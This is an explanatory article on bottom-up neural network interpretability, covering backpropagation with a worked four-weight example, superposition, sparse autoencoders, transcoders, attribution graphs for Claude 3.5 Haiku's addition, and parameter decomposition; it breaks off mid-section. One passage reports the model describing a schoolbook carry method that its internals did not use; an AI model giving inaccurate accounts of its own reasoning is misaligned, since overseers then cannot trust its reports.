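# Explaining neural networks from the bottom up: activations, weights, gradients and update rules

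## What a bottom-up explanation is built from

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights in small, repeated steps until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Engineers design the training procedure but not the method the trained network uses to arrive at its answers, and for most networks nobody knows that method in any detail. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out these methods.

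A bottom-up explanation of a network's behaviour is built from four kinds of quantity, all of which anyone running the network can record. Activations are the numbers that parts of the network output while processing a particular input. Weights determine how activations combine, and they are the same for every input. Gradients are the rates at which the network's error would rise or fall if a given weight or activation changed slightly. Updates are the changes that training makes to the weights, and the update rule is the formula that turns gradients into those changes.

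Top-down explanation starts with the behaviour, a high-level concept such as honesty, or a general law of learning, and works towards the internals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish finding the roles of given components from finding the components that fill given roles. The labels are not settled, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) applies "top-down" to the same research that *UniCog* (2026) classifies as bottom-up.

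### The forward pass

Mathematicians write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Training changes θ using a fixed set of examples, and the finished network then applies the same θ to every new x.

Inside, the simplest kind of network is a stack of layers, and Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the standard recipe. The activations of the first layer are just the input. Every unit in a later layer (a unit is also known as a neuron) multiplies each activation of the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ. For a whole layer at once:

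z = W·a(previous layer) + b

a = φ(z)

Here W is the table of weights between the two layers, b holds the biases, z holds the totals, and a holds the new activations. The last layer's activations are the output. The computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by one table of weights and then by another is the same as multiplying by a single combined table. With ReLU, the input determines which units output zero, so the same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs.

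### Loss, backpropagation and one step of training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Hohm uses half the squared difference between the output and the desired output (the target), averaged over the training examples. The half cancels a factor of two in the derivative.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. One could estimate it crudely, by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, but a model with a billion weights would then need a billion extra forward passes for a single correction. Backpropagation gets the whole list from one pass forward and one pass back. It is the chain rule of calculus, applied in a convenient order:

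1. Run the forward pass and store every total z and every activation a.
2. At each output unit, compute an error signal δ, the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's total. This is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the slope of φ at z.
3. Move back one layer. A unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and the sum is then multiplied by the slope of φ at the unit's own total. Repeat until the first layer of weights.
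4. For each weight, multiply the error signal of the receiving unit by the activation of the sending unit. The product is that weight's gradient. (For a bias, the gradient is the error signal itself.)

In symbols, for the weight wᵢⱼ from unit j to unit i, the last step is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · aⱼ

and a good deal follows from this short formula. If the sending unit was silent, the gradient on the weight is zero however large the error was. It also shows that the four kinds of record are not independent of one another. Anyone who has the weights, the input and the target can recompute the activations and then the gradients.

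Gradient descent, the simplest update rule, moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. If the gradient on a weight is negative, raising that weight lowers the loss, and the minus sign in the update rule means the weight is raised. In Hohm's version, the procedure averages the gradient over all the training examples, takes one step, and repeats the calculation with the new weights until they settle. Large models use more elaborate rules, such as Adam, which also use the gradient.

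### A network with four weights

For a small enough network, all of this fits on half a page. One such network feeds a single number to two ReLU units and outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. It has no biases and no ReLU at the output. The input weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the output weights are 0.4 and 0.7. The training example has input 1 and target 1.

In the forward pass, the first unit's total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so its activation is 0.5. The second unit's total is −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.2. The target is 1, so the loss is half of (0.2 − 1)², or 0.32.

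The backward pass starts with the error signal at the output, 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Multiplying it by the two activations gives the gradients on the output weights, −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 and −0.8 × 0 = 0. The error signal then passes back through the output weights to the two units. For the first unit, this gives −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32. The slope of ReLU there and the input are both 1, so the gradient on the first input weight is also −0.32. For the second unit, it gives −0.56, but the unit's total is negative, so the slope of ReLU is 0. Both of the second unit's weights therefore have gradient zero, the output weight because the unit's activation is 0 and the input weight because the slope is 0.

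With a step size of 0.1, the first unit's weights increase to 0.532 and 0.44, and the second unit's don't change. The output on the same example becomes 0.532 × 0.44 ≈ 0.234, and the loss falls to about 0.293.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Input weight | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Output weight | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Activation on input 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient on input weight | −0.32 | 0 |
| Gradient on output weight | −0.4 | 0 |
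| Input weight after the step | 0.532 | −0.3 |
| Output weight after the step | 0.44 | 0.7 |

Each of these records alone gives only part of the explanation. The weights show that the second unit exists, has the larger output weight and will fire on any negative input. (On an input of −1, it alone produces the output of 0.21.) But they don't show which inputs actually arrive. The activations show that this input does not use the second unit, but not whether the unit is inactive on all other inputs too. The gradients show that this example cannot change the second unit's weights, however often training repeats it. The updates show only what changed: one weight rose by 0.032, another by 0.04, and two stayed the same.

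Together they make a complete explanation. The network outputs 0.2 because the first unit halves the input and the output weight multiplies the result by 0.4, while the second unit is off. The explanation also lets us predict that plain gradient descent will never change the second unit's weights if every training input is positive. Someone who studied only the network's behaviour on positive inputs would never discover the second unit, because deleting it would not change those outputs.

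### Nothing hidden, a great deal to read

The same openness holds at any size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, put it flatly: "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Researchers in many sciences have to infer the equations that govern their system from observations. In deep learning the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can log every weight, activation and gradient along the way. (This is true for whoever runs the network. A customer typing into a company's chatbot sees only text.)

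According to Simon and colleagues, the obstacle is the complexity of training, which is nonlinear and involves enormous numbers of coupled quantities. Even four weights are enough to show the coupling. The gradient on the first unit's input weight contains the output weight as a factor, so changing the output weight alters the next correction to the input weight. After the step above, the error at the output has shrunk from −0.8 to about −0.77, but the gradient on that input weight has grown in magnitude, from −0.32 to about −0.34. One can follow this by hand for a single pair of weights, but not for billions of them over a long training run. The outcome also depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate, and on the data, which nobody has managed to characterise simply even though anybody can inspect it.

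A full recording is a starting point, and it is easy to underestimate how much more an explanation requires. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that better tools have made this even easier to underestimate, by widening the gap between "seeing a feature and understanding the computation". A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Researchers may be able to read a property off the activations even when the network doesn't use it. They may also find that removing a component damages the behaviour without learning what the component did.

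### The parts of a transformer

Most current work on large networks concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 100,000. For each token in the vocabulary, it outputs an estimated probability that the token comes next. In Hohm's example, after "The capital of Germany is" the model should give most of the probability to "Berlin", much less to "Bonn", and even less to "Paris". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, summed over the text.

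*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer in a way that suits bottom-up work, and much of the later literature uses its vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position, a running total to which each layer adds its output. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix of weights, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream itself computes nothing and serves only as a channel between layers. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is exactly the embedding plus whatever each layer wrote, and a researcher can separate it back into those parts. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token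 (the logits), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Two kinds of layer take turns writing to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one position in the text to another. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the stream, a query, a key and a value, each with its own weight matrix. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to one. The head then averages the values in those proportions, passes the average through an output matrix, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key weights determine where a head takes information from, separately from the value and output weights, which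 determine what information it moves.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In its basic form, it is a larger version of the four-weight network, with weights in, a nonlinearity, and weights out. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They suppose that the neurons' signals must overlap in the stream, which the field calls superposition. Their own results came from toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they say they had found MLP layers much harder to understand.

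### Circuits, and the word "mechanistic"

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before transformers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn neurons with interpretable meanings. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones.

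The research programme that gave bottom-up explanation its present form began at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the field to biology at the arrival of the microscope, and asked what would happen if researchers treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections. They did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, or weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out computations that a person can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

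A simple example is a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. One of these neurons receives input from a cruder curve detector of the same orientation in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between them are arranged along a curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one has found pieces of curve in the right places. This mechanism can be read directly from the weights, without inferring it from the network's behaviour.

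Olah and colleagues valued circuits because claims about them are small enough to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But each such claim covers very little of what the network does. They expected that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, and the ambitions of the bottom-up programme rest largely on that expectation. They had already met the main obstacle, which is that a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal.

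*Zoom In* also speaks of "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", and the adjective caught on. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, have written its history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, then the dominant method in computer vision, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that mattered for a decision and which were attracting growing scepticism. The first explicit definition came from Elhage and colleagues in 2021, who likened the work to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. After that the meaning spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses:

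- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that account for some or all of the path from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of one particular community, which grew up largely around AI safety and published mostly on blogs and forums until 2023.
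- In the broad cultural sense, it is the whole of interpretability research.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic" produce some odd results. Activation patching is a technique that swaps an activation for its value from another input. A popular guide to the field classified it as mechanistic, but classified the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Gradient-based attribution has since become a standard mechanistic tool, although it is closely related to the saliency maps that the word was meant to exclude.

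Recent surveys have not settled what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Sharkey and colleagues use the term only for work on how a model solves a general class of problems, not on why it made a particular decision. Barez and colleagues define it as the study of how internal mechanisms relate to behaviour, and say the field's scope and standards are still evolving. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. They also say it has recently split into an ambitious camp, which wants full explanations, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases.

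Bottom-up explanation is closest to mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, but its emphasis differs. Mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on finished networks, and therefore on activations and weights. It has mostly left aside how and why mechanisms form, which Simon and colleagues see as a promising area for research. Explaining that requires studying gradients and updates as well.

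## Activations: what the network represents on an input

Activations are the easiest of the four records to begin with, because a researcher can change the input and immediately see which numbers change. To explain the network from its activations, researchers usually record them over many inputs, look for a direction that tracks some property, split the activations into many such directions at once, and then alter the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

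The main difficulty in recording activations is storing them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, on 500 million tokens of web text and recorded the residual stream at layer 12, a vector of 2,304 numbers for every token.

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction in activation space that represents whether a sentence's subject is plural. They can average the activation vectors from sentences with plural subjects, then subtract the average from sentences with singular subjects. The result is a direction, d. For a new activation x, the dot product d · x (the sum of the products of matching entries) should be higher when the subject is plural. A linear probe refines this method by training a small classifier to find the best direction, but both methods require the researcher to choose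 the property in advance.

### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the simpler method of reading one neuron at a time doesn't always work. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

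Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs can be negative, and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
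|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 alone is misleading because it outputs −0.5 for both B and C, so a label such as "the A neuron" doesn't fully describe it. Reading along each feature's direction works much better. When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are negative, so a ReLU removes the negative readings and recovers the feature perfectly. When two features are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the layer outputs zero. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

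An activation alone also doesn't determine what went into it. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is A and B each at strength 1, but it is also A and B each at strength 2 plus C at strength 1. To choose between these, one has to assume that the explanation with less in it is the right one.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds that assumption into a small network of its own. It takes a recorded activation x, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild x from them:

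z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁, averaged over the recorded activations

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, which penalizes using many features. (In the two-unit example, the strengths 1, 1, 0 add 2λ to the loss and the strengths 2, 2, 1 add 5λ.) Each column of W_dec is an estimated direction for one of the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, a standard choice, which gives 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features or with learned thresholds. Researchers don't have to name the properties in advance. They, or more often another language model, label each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

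An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computes the activations at the next. A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. Transcoders also make circuits easier to trace. If SAEs are used on either side of an MLP layer, a path between their features has to pass through thousands of the layer's own neurons, each with its nonlinearity. Transcoder features replace those neurons, so a researcher can follow a path directly through them.

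### Patching and ablation

The methods described so far only observe activations. To learn whether the network uses what it represents, researchers change an activation partway through a forward pass and let the rest of the computation run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but later layers may never normally receive that value. Patching replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input. Steering multiplies the activation by a factor, which can be negative.

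*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with the logit difference, the score of the right next word minus the score of a chosen wrong one. After "The parents", that is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Suppose the difference is 4 on this input and −4 on "The parent". If patching one neuron with its value from "The parent" lowers the difference from 4 to 1, patching that neuron alone covers three of the eight points between the two inputs.

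To test a whole circuit, Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the logit difference remains. They call this score faithfulness, which is 0 for a model with every component ablated and 1 for the intact model. They also ablate only the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined these tools in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

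The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They then replaced the model's MLP neurons with these features and called the result a replacement model. On average, 235 features are active per token, which is few enough to study, but they reproduce the MLP outputs only roughly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts.

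To study a single prompt they repaired the imitation for that prompt. They added back whatever the transcoder had got wrong at each layer, as "error nodes" with no interpretation, and froze the attention patterns at the values the real model had computed. The repaired version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the original outputs, though only on that prompt. It also makes the interactions between features linear. The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is a plain sum of contributions, each one the activation of an earlier feature multiplied by a connection strength:

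contribution of s to t = aₛ · w(s→t)

An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically reducing the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes".

Addition suits this method because the researchers can check every case. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Within that range, the plot completely describes the feature, so they don't have to guess what it represents from sample texts.

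On 36 + 59, the graph has parallel pathways and no step that carries a 1. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another handles only the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for exactly that pair, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". There is also a pathway of intermediate precision. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

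The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs something like them. A feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Call it p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y). Then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right is then positive as well, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4. No single step can get from the digits to their sum, and there has to be an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations.

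The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the real one. They set each group of features to the negative of its normal value, a stronger intervention than ablation. Inhibiting "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit pathway, left the size pathway mostly intact, and made the model answer 98. Inhibiting the rough-size features had the opposite effect and left the last digit unchanged. This is good evidence that the pathways are separate, but weaker evidence about what happens inside them. The answer 98 looks as though the model added 9 to itself because the 6 was missing, but by the same logic inhibiting "ends in 9" should give 92, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the digits.

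Lindsey and colleagues found the same table entry, the feature for 6 plus 9, active outside arithmetic prompts, in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

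The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer prompt didn't show that method. It contained the same addition features as the graph for the short prompt, so a model's description of its own method can't replace examining its internals. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes made its answers correct.

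Addition was a favourable case, though. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Neurons reconsidered

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that reads both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images.

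The larger change in 2026 was a challenge to the assumption that neurons are too tangled to build circuits from. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP layer, after its last weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations from before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

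They then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues traced the same question in Llama, found 257 important neurons, and picked out 23 whose labels fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found. Steering five of the six groups changed Llama's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. Turning a single neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

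Individual neurons still don't always match the label of their group. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Neurons are still in superposition, but this no longer means that a researcher must train a dictionary of features before tracing a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features performed much better than neurons, but they only tested neurons with weak activations set to zero. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs but not with cross-layer transcoders, so how neurons compare directly with cross-layer transcoders is still an open question. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

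### Features in random networks

A more basic worry is that the features might come from the method rather than from what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well a model could use it to tell where the feature was active. In the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score does not prove that a feature reflects a learned computation.

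One possible explanation follows from the mathematics of superposition. Language is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences. If a layer's input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same coefficients z on different directions. Even random weights therefore preserve the sparse structure, and an SAE can find it.

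Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, because they found a difference that the standard score misses. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. Features of the random copies were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, with a trained language model and a partly random SAE. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. On Gemma-2-2B, they then compared ordinary SAEs with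 versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions nearly matched the ordinary ones on interpretability scores. On a test of editing facts by swapping features, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

That last comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. "Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or within about 37 degrees. A direction with that much freedom can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse on the editing test, at 0.57 to 0.62, and much worse at reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders. The results on artificial data are more troubling, because the right answer was known and most of the SAEs missed it.

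Automatic scores can also miss failures in labelling attribution graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model grouped and named the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Of the 1,885 groups, 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism and around two-thirds had names that described surface tokens, such as "plus sign". The groups still did well on the usual interpretability scores. This doesn't refute the pathways for 36 + 59, which rest on plots of every sum and on interventions, but it suggests that finding them took a person who knew what to look for. Even Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 detected sums ending in 5.

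### Splitting, error and missing attention

Feature splitting happens when a dictionary divides a concept more finely than the explanation needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries gave narrower features. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that the general feature covers something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". To deal with splitting, the researchers group features by hand, which is slow and depends on judgement. A smaller dictionary splits less but captures less of the model. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, are a more principled attempt, but they were among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the true features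 in the artificial data.

The unexplained error sometimes contains the computation we want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal back any further. Bigger dictionaries reduce the error, and working with neurons avoids it, because neurons are the model's own parts and don't have to be reconstructed.

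Freezing attention leaves a different part of the computation unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published an extension on their Transformer Circuits Thread that traces attention patterns back to pairs of features. They call it a significant improvement but say many questions about attention remain open.

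### What activations leave out

The main limitation of activations is that they show what a network represents but not how its weights compute it, and better dictionaries would not remove this limitation. In the four-weight network, changing the second unit's input weight from −0.3 to −3 would leave every activation on positive inputs unchanged, but the network would behave differently on an input of −1.

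Attribution graphs give a partial answer, because their arrows depend on weights as well as activations. But each graph holds for only one prompt, and its MLP weights come from the transcoder, not the original network. Ameisen and colleagues also computed feature-to-feature connections that are the same for every prompt. For addition, these were mostly readable, with features for the expected digit pairs connecting to a "say a number ending in 5" feature. Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections had no effect on behaviour because they joined features that are never active together. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report preliminary results in which a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model, which its activations alone may not show.

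A transcoder can reproduce a network's activations while computing them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the real one. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read but may be false. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, the transcoder replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The usual sparsity penalty encouraged this. The paper also reports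 early signs that, in real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. If both match the activations equally well, comparing activations cannot determine which circuit is right.

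## Weights: the computation that holds for every input

Transcoders that match the same activations can imply different circuits, so the next place to look is the weights, which carry out the computation. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them doesn't have to be redone for each prompt, and it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Weights don't come divided into meaningful parts. A researcher can compare a neuron's activation with the text because it changes with the input, but a weight is constant, and its role depends on what the units at both ends represent. Under superposition, each unit may represent several things at once. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often a single MLP weight makes sense on its own. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens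 where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In the small language model Pythia-70m, only 0.4% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

### Reading weights directly

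The earliest successes came from multiplying matrices along a path through the network. Elhage and colleagues did this for attention heads in 2021. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query, computed from the current position's vector x, and a key, computed from an earlier position's vector y:

score = (W_Q·x) · (W_K·y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

Only the product W_QᵀW_K, the query-key matrix, affects the score. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight would change both matrices but no score, so interpreting either matrix alone can mislead. Similarly, the head multiplies what it reads by the value matrix and then by the output matrix, so the product W_O·W_V, the output-value matrix, determines what it writes.

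In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, these products can be extended to the vocabulary. Multiplying the query-key matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. Multiplying the output-value matrix by the embedding and the unembedding gives the effect of attending to a token on every next-token score. From these tables, Elhage and colleagues could read phrases such as "keep … in mind", along with an error the model was bound to make. If one head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in", because the current word changes only how much the head attends to "keep", not the effect of attending to it.

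*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier units that match its own curve and negative weights from units that respond to conflicting orientations. The weights for one orientation are roughly a rotated copy of the weights for another. The team used these rules to set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting network by hand, without training it. This is a demanding check on an explanation, because a network built from a description that left out something essential wouldn't work.

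Both methods depended on favourable conditions. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer interrupts the chain of matrix products, and most neurons have less clear meanings than the curve detectors. A computation may also be spread across several attention heads, so that no single head's matrices show it.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that the network uses separately, whether or not they coincide with neurons or heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the most complete version, which they call VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum:

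W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V, its read direction, and outputs U, its write direction, scaled by the result. Δ is the remainder after subtracting these terms from the weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank-one terms subcomponents, since a full mechanism may combine several of them from different matrices, but we call them pieces here. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

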